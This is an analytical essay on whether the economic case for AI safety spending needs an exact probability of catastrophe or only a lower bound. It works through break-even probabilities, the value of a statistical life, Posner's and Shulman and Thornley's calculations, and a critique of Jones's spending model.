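# Whether the economic case for AI safety spending needs an exact probability of catastrophe or only a lower bound

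## How a small chance of catastrophe enters a cost-benefit calculation

Analysts use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a public measure is worthwhile, by comparing the total amount people would pay for its benefits with its total cost. US federal agencies have applied it to environmental and other regulations since the early 1980s. Economists have recently begun to apply it to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will kill a large part of humanity, either because someone uses the technology to make weapons or because people lose control of it.

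Cost-benefit calculations tend to justify spending large amounts on preventing catastrophe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that under most of the assumptions he tried, the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its GDP every year on lowering the risk. However, he told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly how much spending would be right. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue more generally that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, and that the case for this does not depend on longtermism, the view that gives great weight to people in the far future. Yet there is no agreed probability of an AI catastrophe, and published estimates run from below 0.01% to above 95%.

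Public argument over the estimates, known in the field as "p(doom)", grew sharply in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. By the end of the month, Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) said AI risk had gone mainstream. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data supported Hubinger's figure. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, writes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has himself offered 10% to 20%, calls such numbers a wild guess. These objections are serious if the economic case for safety spending needs an exact probability, but weaker if it needs only a lower bound.

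### Expected value and the value of a statistical life

The expected value of a loss is its size multiplied by its probability. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, uses tsunamis as an example. If a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century on average, the expected toll is 2,500 deaths a year. A warning system that prevented many of those deaths at a moderate cost would be worth having, and Posner notes that this conclusion doesn't require a sophisticated estimate of the value of a life. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places the cost would probably exceed the benefit, because the yearly cost of protection must be compared with the expected yearly loss, not the full toll of the disaster.

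The same multiplication works for an event that has never happened, though the result is harder to picture. A 1% chance that everyone in a country of 340 million dies amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths. The actual number of deaths would be either zero or 340 million, and the expected figure is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities.

Economists compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the standard example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL does not measure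 what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and the EPA has proposed replacing the term because it sounds like a price on individual lives.

Jones values a statistical life at $10 million, a round figure that is now slightly low for US policy. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, and the department's value was last below $10 million for 2016. At $10 million, each person would be willing to pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of US GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones adds that this willingness to pay must be multiplied by a measure of how effective the spending is, since money spent on safety may remove only part of the danger. It is also unclear whether a value drawn from small individual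 risks can be applied to the death of a whole population.

### Point probabilities, ranges and floors

The calculation uses the baseline risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if nobody spends anything on preventing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from 2026, requires anyone applying such a probability to specify the event, the setting in which the AI operates, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number. People often leave out these details. Scribner notes that some of those who talk about "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The time span can also change when a claim is repeated. Hubinger wrote of the next decade, but Shendruk, in criticising the claim, restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

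Estimates of the probability of a given event over a given period can be more or less specific. A point probability is a single number, such as 1% within ten years. A range, such as 0.1% to 5%, leaves open where the probability lies between its two ends. Someone who defends a floor, or lower bound, of 0.5% has to explain why the probability is at least that high, but doesn't have to say whether it is 1% or 50%.

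Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%. That figure is an upper bound. It is compatible with a risk of 0.4% or 0.004%, so it does not establish a lower bound.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe to analyze whether two rival states would keep an agreement to restrain AI development. It assumes that the chance of catastrophe without coordination is at least 10%, and that winning the race alone is worth at most 1.5 on its payoff scale. Breaking the agreement then looks rational only to a state that rates its chance of winning above 74%. This threshold follows if keeping the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, since 1 ÷ (0.9 × 1.5) ≈ 0.74.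 At a 20% risk, the threshold rises to 83%. Any risk above 10% strengthens the case for keeping the agreement, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact probability.

The lower bound is open to challenge. It rests partly on a survey of machine-learning researchers and partly on the choice of subject. The analysis sets aside low probabilities as irrelevant because states that saw little risk would not be negotiating. That is reasonable for a study of treaties, but an argument about whether to spend money on the risk at all would be assuming what it needs to prove if it did the same.

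### The basic test

Let p be the baseline risk, L the value of the loss if the catastrophe happens, r the fraction of the risk that a measure removes, and C what the measure costs. Without the measure the expected loss is p × L. With it, the probability falls to p × (1 − r), and the expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L. The difference between the two is the expected benefit, and the measure passes if this is at least as large as the cost:

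p × r × L ≥ C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, at which the expected benefit exactly equals the cost:

p* = C ÷ (r × L)

The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million per life, the loss of all of them comes to $3,400 trillion. Suppose a one-off safety programme costs $850 billion, roughly 3% of a year's GDP, and removes a tenth of the risk. Its expected benefit is the baseline risk multiplied by $340 trillion, so it breaks even at a baseline risk of 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

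The programme costs each American $2,500. At a baseline risk of 0.25%, it lowers each person's chance of dying in the catastrophe by a tenth, which is 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $2,500 per person, the same as the programme's cost.

| Baseline risk | Expected deaths averted | Expected benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
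| 0.01% | 3,400 | $34 billion | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 34,000 | $340 billion | 0.4 |
| 0.25% | 85,000 | $850 billion | 1 |
| 1% | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion | 4 |
| 20% | 6.8 million | $68 trillion | 80 |

The programme's expected benefit rises with the probability of catastrophe, so if it passes the cost-benefit test at one probability, it passes at every higher one. Anyone who accepts a lower bound above the break-even point of 0.25%, together with the other inputs, has to approve the programme. Someone who believes the probability is 1% and someone who believes it is 20% would therefore both approve it, although their estimates of its benefit differ by a factor of twenty. A range from 0.1% to 5% does not settle the matter by itself because it includes values on both sides of the break-even point. With an upper bound of 0.1%, the programme fails the test.

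This agreement depends on the programme and its price. If removing the same tenth of the risk cost $17 trillion, the break-even probability would be 5%, so the person who estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe would reject the programme, while the person who estimates 20% would still accept it. The threshold also depends on how much of the risk the programme removes and the value assigned to each life. A programme that removed a hundredth of the risk for $850 billion would break even at 2.5%. If each life were valued at the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million, the original programme would break even at about 0.18%.

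Some arguments for safety work leave out the baseline risk. Gowers (2026) reasons in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, since the world has more than eight billion people. It would be far too high if 0.1% meant a thousandth of the existing risk. With a baseline risk of 10%, that reduction would save a little over 800,000 lives in expectation. A reduction in percentage points is the baseline risk multiplied by the fraction removed (p × r), so anyone who knows the reduction doesn't need either number separately. But the baseline still limits how large the reduction can be, since no programme can take a tenth of a percentage point off a risk of 0.05%.

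### Wide margins and narrow ones

Posner used a rougher version of the break-even calculation in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). His method, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, divides what society spends each year on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability implied by that spending. If the best estimate of the true probability is much higher, society is spending too little. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) traces the method to a rule that the American judge Learned Hand proposed for negligence cases, under which a party is liable for omitting a precaution that costs less than the expected harm.

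Parson's main objection is that the shortcut leaves out how much spending lowers the risk. For the $850 billion programme, dividing cost by loss gives 0.025%, a tenth of the correct break-even probability, because the division is valid only if the money removes the whole danger. If no available measure can reduce a catastrophic risk, the right amount to spend on avoiding it is zero, however probable it is. The shortcut also compares totals, but the best level of spending depends on how much the last dollar lowers the risk. Parson shows that if each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability p by a constant a%, the best ratio of spending to loss is a × p, which equals p only when a is 1.

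He still tolerates the method when the numbers are far apart, and two of Posner's examples show why. When Posner wrote, the world spent about $4 million a year on the danger from asteroids. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, which Posner valued as a loss of $3 quadrillion, so the spending implied a probability of about 1 in 800 million a year. The estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000 a year, which makes the expected loss $12 billion a year. Another $4 million would pay for itself if it removed one three-thousandth of the risk. The case for spending more would still be strong even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

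The other example concerns a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had a very remote chance of starting a chain reaction that would destroy the Earth. Posner estimated the collider's net benefit at $400 million before counting this risk. At a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, the risk cost $500 million, so the project should not have gone ahead. Parson replaced that probability with an upper bound from a European assessment, 1 in 500 million, which cut the cost to $10 million and made the project worthwhile. Modest changes in the assumed benefits of the research could also reverse the conclusion. Both probabilities were loose guesses, and the decision here depended on which one was used.

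A lower bound can replace an exact probability when it is far above the break-even point, provided that the break-even point is itself sound. For the $850 billion programme, that point depends on several assumptions. One is that the programme would remove a tenth of AI risk, a fraction nobody has measured. The $3.4 quadrillion figure multiplies a price for small risks by an entire population, and leaves out foreigners and future generations. The cost includes only the money, although a programme that slowed AI down would also delay its benefits. Governments also usually have to decide how much to spend and on which danger, not just whether to fund a single programme. It is also unclear whether anyone can defend a lower bound above 0.25%, and whether expected value is the right guide when nobody can estimate the probability precisely.

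## What averting a catastrophe is worth

In the break-even formula, doubling the value of the loss halves the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the spending. Writers on catastrophe have chosen very different values for the loss. They disagree about what a life is worth when a whole population faces the same danger, and about whether to count foreigners and people not yet born.

### Asteroids, a collider and a $400 billion programme

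In *Catastrophe*, Posner used values that look low today. He put the loss from an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, or $2 million per death, a fifth of the figure Jones uses. For the Brookhaven collider, he put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, or roughly $100,000 for each of the six billion people then alive. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over a decade after discounting.

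The low value affected Parson's verdict on the collider. With the European upper bound on the probability, the risk cost only $10 million, so the collider passed the test. At $10 million per life, the risk would have cost about $1 billion at the same probability, and the collider would have failed.

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny estimated the cost of saving one year of life by defending the Earth against asteroids, without putting a price on a life. He assumed that a $20 billion system would halve a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction over the century. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, with 10 billion people alive at any time, extinction would destroy 16 quadrillion years of life. Halving the risk would therefore save an expected 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 each. If humanity would otherwise last only 1,000 years, the cost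 rises to $4,000 per year of life, which is still cheap by the standards of American health care.

Nearly all of the life years Matheny counts belong to people who don't exist yet. If we count only 10 billion living people, with 40 years left each, the same system saves 200,000 life years at $100,000 each, which is comparable to the cost per life year of ordinary medical care.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes? Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object to judging a total like Matheny's against the thresholds of standard cost-benefit analysis, because a government that funded every project that passed would spend more than most of its citizens would accept. Their own calculation uses official US values and counts only American lives. It covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI together, and defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5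 billion people.

They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, counting only existential catastrophes, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, which is 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion. After allowing for Americans who would die of something else first, they put each American's chance of dying this way within ten years at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk from car accidents.

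That 1% is a point estimate, and the calculation of benefits doesn't use it. Shulman and Thornley assume instead that a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
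- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

So the benefit exceeds the cost by about 60%, even with deliberately unfavourable inputs. With a VSL of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and their best estimate of a 0.5-percentage-point risk reduction, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

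Shulman and Thornley write that, for their risk estimates, it "often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". This is true, but their minimum reduction of 0.1 percentage points still rests on an assumption about the baseline. With a baseline of 1.85%, the programme has to remove about a twentieth of the risk. With a baseline of 0.2%, it would have to remove half. If the programme always removed the same twentieth, the conservative calculation would fail at any baseline below about 1.15%. The more generous calculation assumes a cut of 0.5 points, more than a quarter of the 1.85% risk. If that share stayed the same, the calculation would hold down to a baseline of about 0.09%. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point figure with a plausibility check, not a measurement, asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit the current evidence and judge whether the programme would prevent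 a catastrophe in at least one.

Most of the money in the proposed programme would go to pandemic defences such as vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion over the decade. On the conservative inputs, that $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. If the risk from AI is 1% over the decade, the spending has to cut that risk by about one part in 650. If the risk is 0.01%, the spending has to cut it by about a sixth. A low lower bound is therefore enough to justify a budget of this size, provided that the spending does reduce the risk.

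The economist Justin Wolfers has also made the case to a general audience. *Behind Every Number is a Person* (Wolfers, 2026) summarizes his September 2026 essay comparing AI safety to airbags. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save around 5,000 lives, worth $50 billion at $10 million each. Wolfers applies the same logic to AI and cites Jones's finding that spending 1% of GDP a year, more than $300 billion, would be justified.

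The comparison with airbags explains the value of a statistical life (VSL) well, but it is less useful for estimating what AI safety spending achieves. Crash records show how many lives airbags save. To break even, $300 billion a year on AI safety would have to save 30,000 American lives a year in expectation. That means lowering the yearly chance of losing the whole US population by about 1 in 11,000, a change too small to confirm from any record of past catastrophes.

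### Stretching a price for small risks

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) by asking people what they would pay for safety, or by observing what they pay for bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. These choices often involve changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000. The risks from AI catastrophe may be hundreds of times larger, and increasing the payment in proportion to the risk soon gives amounts that nobody could pay.

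An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, or $2.24 million over 40 years. At $10 million per life, removing a 22% risk of death would be worth about $2.2 million, so the person would have to give up nearly all of that consumption to pay for it. The $3,400 trillion loss in the running example is about 117 years of US GDP, and nobody could collect that much as a payment.

This matters less for the break-even point than it seems to. At a baseline risk of 0.25%, the $850 billion programme lowers each person's risk by 1 in 4,000, at a cost of $2,500 per person. That reduction is a little outside the range of the usual studies, but most households could pay for it over several years. At a baseline of 20%, the programme's calculated benefit is $200,000 per person, which is more than people could pay. But that benefit is 80 times the cost, so even a drastic correction would not change the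 decision.

This limit matters more for expensive measures. The $17 trillion version of the programme costs $50,000 per person. At a 5% baseline risk, it breaks even only if people would pay that much to reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Many couldn't afford to, so the true break-even probability is above 5%. Jones's model accounts for this by treating each additional dollar of lost consumption as more harmful than the last.

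The VSL may also be too low for a catastrophe. It measures what people would pay for more safety, and that amount is limited by their income. Income doesn't limit what they would demand for accepting a danger that someone else creates, and many people might refuse any sum for a 20% chance of death. The kind of death may matter too. Shulman and Thornley note that the EPA and the British Treasury have each recommended a higher value for cancer risks than for accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be worse. They suggest also using a higher value for deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic.

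People may also consider extinction worse than the sum of the individual deaths. In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today. These answers suggest that the VSL leaves something out, but they don't put a dollar value on it. They also vary so much with the wording that a government would struggle to base an official value on them.

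The value of averting a death also depends on how many years of life the person would lose. W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University has newly estimated the value of a year of life from the extra pay that workers receive for risk. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026), his estimate is $600,000 to $800,000 at a 3% discount rate. Discounting makes later years count for less, so 40 remaining years count as about 23. Viscusi's range therefore implies a value of $14 million to $18.5 million for the life of an average American with 40 years left. At those values, the $850 billion programme would break even at a baseline risk of between 0.14% and 0.18%.

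Viscusi's value for a life year depends on the discount rate, because the same value for a whole life spreads over more or fewer effective years. He finds that a life year is worth much less without discounting, and more than twice as much at a 10% rate. Multiplying his $600,000 to $800,000 per life year by 40 undiscounted years would give $24 million to $32 million per life, far more than his estimates support.

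Counting life years can also lower the value of preventing a catastrophe that is years away. Jones reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million for a risk that arrives in ten years, because a person with 40 years left today will have 30 by then. This raises the break-even probability in the running example to 0.33%. This reduction weights every year equally. With a 3% discount rate, 30 years are worth about 85% as much as 40, which gives $8.5 million and a break-even probability of 0.29%.

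Health economists often use much lower values. Shulman and Thornley repeat their conservative calculation at $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year in full health) and get a benefit of $412 billion, barely above the $400 billion cost. At the older threshold of $50,000, the benefit would be $206 billion and the full programme would fail, although they believe many of its parts would still pass. They reply that the older threshold never had much justification and that analysts have not updated it for inflation or rising incomes since the mid-1990s. That is a fair objection to $50,000. But even the bottom of Viscusi's $600,000 to $800,000 range is six times their $100,000, a gap wide enough to decide whether a programme with a narrow margin passes.

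### Foreigners and future generations

The table shows how the break-even probability for the $850 billion programme depends on the value of a life and on whose lives count. In every row the programme removes a tenth of the risk. The rows for future generations are based on 3.4 million American births a year (1% of the population), with each life valued at $10 million.

| Lives counted | Value of the loss | Break-even probability |
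|---|---|---|
| Living Americans at $10 million | $3.4 quadrillion | 0.25% |
| Living Americans at $5 million | $1.7 quadrillion | 0.5% |
| Living Americans at $10 million, everyone else alive at $1 million | $11 quadrillion | 0.077% |
| All 8 billion people alive at $10 million | $80 quadrillion | 0.011% |
| Living Americans and their descendants, discounted at 3% a year | $4.5 quadrillion | 0.19% |
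| The same for 1,000 years, without discounting | $37 quadrillion | 0.023% |
| The same for 1.6 million years, without discounting | $54 quintillion | 1 in 6.4 million |

Halving the value of a statistical life only doubles the threshold, but applying the American value to everyone alive lowers it by a factor of more than 20. The $1 million value for each foreign life is an illustration. People in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, so a method based on willingness to pay assigns their lives a lower value, which many would find hard to defend when everyone faces the same danger.

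Shulman and Thornley leave foreign lives out of their main calculation but see a case for including them, noting that the Biden administration counted harm to other countries when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone under their conservative assumptions, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost. Without an agreement to do so, each government has a reason to let others pay, as the Australian minister Andrew Leigh argued in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

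In valuing future generations, the discount rate matters more than any other input. Counting all future Americans adds only a third to the value of the loss at a 3% rate, but counting those of the next 1,000 years without discounting adds ten times the original value. Leigh thinks the usual rates are unsuitable for lives. At 5% a year, one person alive today would be worth more than 8 billion people living 500 years from now.

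He also describes the deeper disagreement, which he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, a world with more good lives is better, so extinction destroys the value of everyone who would have lived. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but doesn't harm people who never exist. Someone who holds this second view would ignore the last three rows of the table.

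### When any probability above zero is enough

The last row shows a problem with the whole method. As the value of the loss grows, the break-even probability shrinks towards zero. If the future at stake is valuable enough, any lower bound above zero would justify the programme, and almost any other programme too.

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that any certain benefit can be outweighed by a minute chance of a large enough prize. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. However little the man trusts the stranger, a large enough promised reward gives handing over the wallet a positive expected value. Most people conclude that the reasoning is wrong, even if they can't identify the faulty step.

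In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett traces an argument of the same form about AI to Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom argued that preventing extinction is far more valuable than speeding up technology, even if faster progress would save billions of lives and greatly extend human lifespans.

Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, comes close to this style of argument when he tells readers to "keep track of the zeros". He puts the stakes of advanced AI in quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, so trillions in investor losses from safety rules would have "too few zeros" to matter. At $10 million per life, the lives of everyone now alive total about $80 quadrillion. Reaching even one quintillion would take 100 billion lives, which means counting future generations. Wolfers also measures AI's possible benefits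 on this scale. If safety rules delayed those benefits, the cost could have as many zeros as the danger, and the probabilities would matter again.

Very large values also make the calculation depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate. Suppose the safety programme itself has a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, perhaps because it slows careful developers and a reckless one gets ahead. With $54 quintillion at stake, the expected loss is $54 billion. Opponents can always propose another remote possibility of this kind, and a lower bound on the baseline risk does not answer them, because their objection is about the programme's effect.

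Shulman and Thornley agree that following the longtermist argument would lead to policies that voters would not accept. They say governments would pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies with even a very small risk, build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund all this.

The argument for the $400 billion programme counts only people and limits what each life is worth. An estimated 80% or so of the American life years the programme would save belong to people who are already alive. Those years alone are worth $517 billion, so the programme is worth its cost even if future generations count for nothing.

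With that limit, a tiny probability can justify only a small payment. If the chance of losing every living American is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $3.4 billion, or $10 per person, and even a programme that removed the whole risk would be worth no more than that. For comparison, Americans already pay about $18 each per year for airbags. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the programme would be worth at most one cent per person.

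Many people care whether humanity survives them, and a calculation that counts only their own deaths leaves this concern out. Shulman and Thornley would include it by asking what living citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. They estimate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, enough for extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. Putting the same $5 a year towards the $850 billion programme for ten years would lower the break-even probability only from 0.25% to about 0.245%.

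## How Jones's model turns a probability into a spending level

Jones lets the amount of spending vary, whereas the $850 billion programme has a fixed size and can only be approved or rejected. He uses a baseline risk and some assumptions about what money can achieve to work out how much income a society should give up for safety. He gets very large amounts for a risk of 1% and nothing for a risk of 0.1%. The model mixes two units of time, which makes its break-even probability about ten times too low.

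### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, begins by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States, and Jones puts the mortality risk at about 0.3%. People cut back their economic activity to avoid infection, which cost the country nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade or two is at least as large, so Jones suggests that giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be worthwhile.

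The comparison is already an argument from a lower bound, since it only needs the AI risk to be at least 0.3%. Its weakness is that the 4% of GDP is simply what the country lost, and Jones concedes there is little reason to think it was the right amount. At $10 million per life, removing a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, while 4% of GDP comes to about $3,400 per person. By this measure, the loss was worthwhile if it reduced the risk of death by at least 0.034 percentage points. We can't tell from the death toll whether it did, because the 0.3% counts people who died despite the precautions. In 2020, Jones and two other economists, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, estimated what people would have paid to avoid all the pandemic's deaths. Assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%, they got 28% of GDP, seven times the actual loss.

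Two economists who commented on the work doubted that Covid was a good guide. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that Covid caused identifiable deaths and that the costs of the response were well defined, while the AI risk is more speculative and what the money would buy is less clear. Lashkari suggests climate change, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, as another comparison. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents human extinction also protects everyone else, so its spending on Covid is poor evidence of what it would pay to prevent extinction.

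### Giving up consumption for a better chance of survival

Jones uses the comparison mostly to motivate a formal model. It has one typical person, who lives through a first period of T years. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or does not, and the danger never returns. The person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x, choosing x to make this sum as large as possible:

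u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, from consumption during the first period. δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as spending x rises, and 1 − δ(x) is the probability of survival. V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. Death has a utility of zero, and V leaves out future generations in the baseline.

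In Jones's model, income does not depend on safety spending, x, so the model covers money spent on safety while AI development goes ahead as planned. It cannot represent a measure that slows AI down and delays its benefits. Lashkari doubts that reducing the risk can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for lowering the risk would also affect how AI develops.

The best level of spending satisfies what economists call the first-order condition, an equation that holds when no small change in x would make the person better off:

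u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility the person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is how much that dollar lowers the probability of extinction, multiplied by the value of the future life it protects. Lashkari restates the condition in money. If a life is worth $10 million, each person should keep paying until another dollar lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 million.

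Jones also rewrites the condition as a formula for the share of income spent on safety, s:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

In this version, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses values he considers cautious: 0.01 for η, 1% for the risk, and 180 years for v. Their product is 1.8%, which would justify spending about 1.8% of GDP.

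The probability and the effectiveness of spending appear only as a product. A risk of 0.1% with an η of 0.1 would give the same 1.8%, as would a risk of 10% with an η of 0.001. Jones's full model typically produces an η of around 0.2, much higher than his shortcut assumes, which is one reason its spending levels are much larger.

### From a 1% risk to 15.8% of GDP

To get a precise answer, Jones has to say how quickly money lowers the risk. He assumes this function:

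δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × exp(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ0, the baseline. A part of it, (1 − φ)δ0, stays however much anyone spends. The rest is the reducible share, φ, and it shrinks exponentially, which means that each further dollar removes the same fraction of whatever reducible risk remains. N is the number of people paying, and αN sets the speed of the decline. Since nobody has an intuition about αN, Jones derives it from the effectiveness ξ, the fraction of the reducible risk that one year's GDP would remove:

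αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ)

Jones's baseline has a risk of 1%, a reducible share of 0.5, an effectiveness of 0.5 and a period of ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and unlimited spending would lower it to 0.5%. The reducible share and the effectiveness are assumptions that aren't based on measurements.

The baseline also needs a value for the future. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average American consumption. Jones cuts this by a quarter, to 135 years, for a danger ten years away, and discounting at 1% a year lowers it to about 122. He sets the risk-aversion parameter, θ, at 2, so when a person's consumption falls by half, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable.

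If income is set to 1, so that x and s are the same, the first-order condition becomes:

exp(αN × s) = αN × φ × δ0 × 122 × (1 − s)²

At the baseline, αN is 6.93, and 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 is about 4.2, so the first dollars spent on safety are worth about 4.2 times what they cost. The return then falls because each further dollar removes less risk than the one before and leaves the person less to live on. When spending reaches 15.8% of GDP, another dollar lowers the risk by only a third as much as the first did, and giving it up lowers the person's well-being about 1.4 times as much. The return has then fallen by a factor of about 3 × 1.4, or 4.2, so another dollar is worth only what it costs and spending should stop there. At that level, spending has removed two-thirds of the reducible risk, and the chance of extinction is 0.67%.

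In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek give Jones's published baseline for spending as around 16% of GDP. His chapter appears in the same volume.

The best share of GDP to spend varies considerably with the assumed probability. If the baseline risk is 2%, the share rises to 23.2%. At 0.5%, which Jones describes as roughly the level of Covid, it is 8.3%, and at 0.1% it is zero. Solving the same equation at a risk of 20% gives about 46%. Someone who believes the risk is 1% and someone who believes it is 20% would both want to spend a great deal, but the amounts would differ by about 30 percentage points of GDP.

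### Where spending stops being worthwhile

Jones treats zero spending as a test of how robust his result is. The best amount is zero when even the first dollar costs more than it brings, which happens if

αN × φ × δ0 × 122 < 1

He simplifies this by replacing αN with ξ × T. The condition then becomes ξ × T × WTP < 1, where WTP is the willingness to pay, in years of GDP, to remove all the reducible risk. At the baseline, WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 years of GDP, and the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Jones notes that the left side would drop below 1 if φ or ξ were a fifth as large, or if the baseline risk were 0.1%.

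Jones does not solve the condition for the break-even probability, but it can be calculated from his numbers. In the simplified version, it is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 120), or 0.33%. In the exact version, it is 1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 122), or 0.24%. The simplified figure is higher because it assumes the first dollars are only as effective as the average dollar when a whole year's GDP is spent. In the model, the first dollars are more effective than average because they are spent while most of the risk remains.

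The risk-aversion parameter, θ, does not affect this threshold, because someone who has spent nothing on safety has not yet become poorer. It affects only how much to spend. At a 1% risk, the best level of safety spending would be about 18% of GDP if θ is 1 and about 14% if θ is 3.

Above the threshold, the best amount to spend rises steeply with the risk. It is 1% of GDP at a baseline risk of 0.26%, 5% at 0.37%, and 10% at 0.58%. Someone who could defend a lower bound of 0.26%, and who accepted the other inputs, would have to agree to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, without naming an exact probability. Jones told Gilson that the size of the risk is uncertain, but that any risk above zero is a reason to act, given how much people value their lives. His own model does not support this, because the best amount at a risk of 0.1% is nothing. The case for spending therefore needs a lower bound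 above the threshold.

### Ten years of costs against one year of income

These thresholds are too low because the model measures costs and benefits in different units. Its period lasts ten years, and in a footnote Jones sets one year's GDP equal to a tenth of the period's income. A share of 15.8% therefore means 15.8% of ten years' GDP, and Jones also describes the money as spent every year for a decade. The value of life should then also be a multiple of ten years' consumption, or about 12, but Jones enters it as a multiple of one year's consumption, about 122. This makes the benefit of safety look ten times as large, relative to its cost, as it should.

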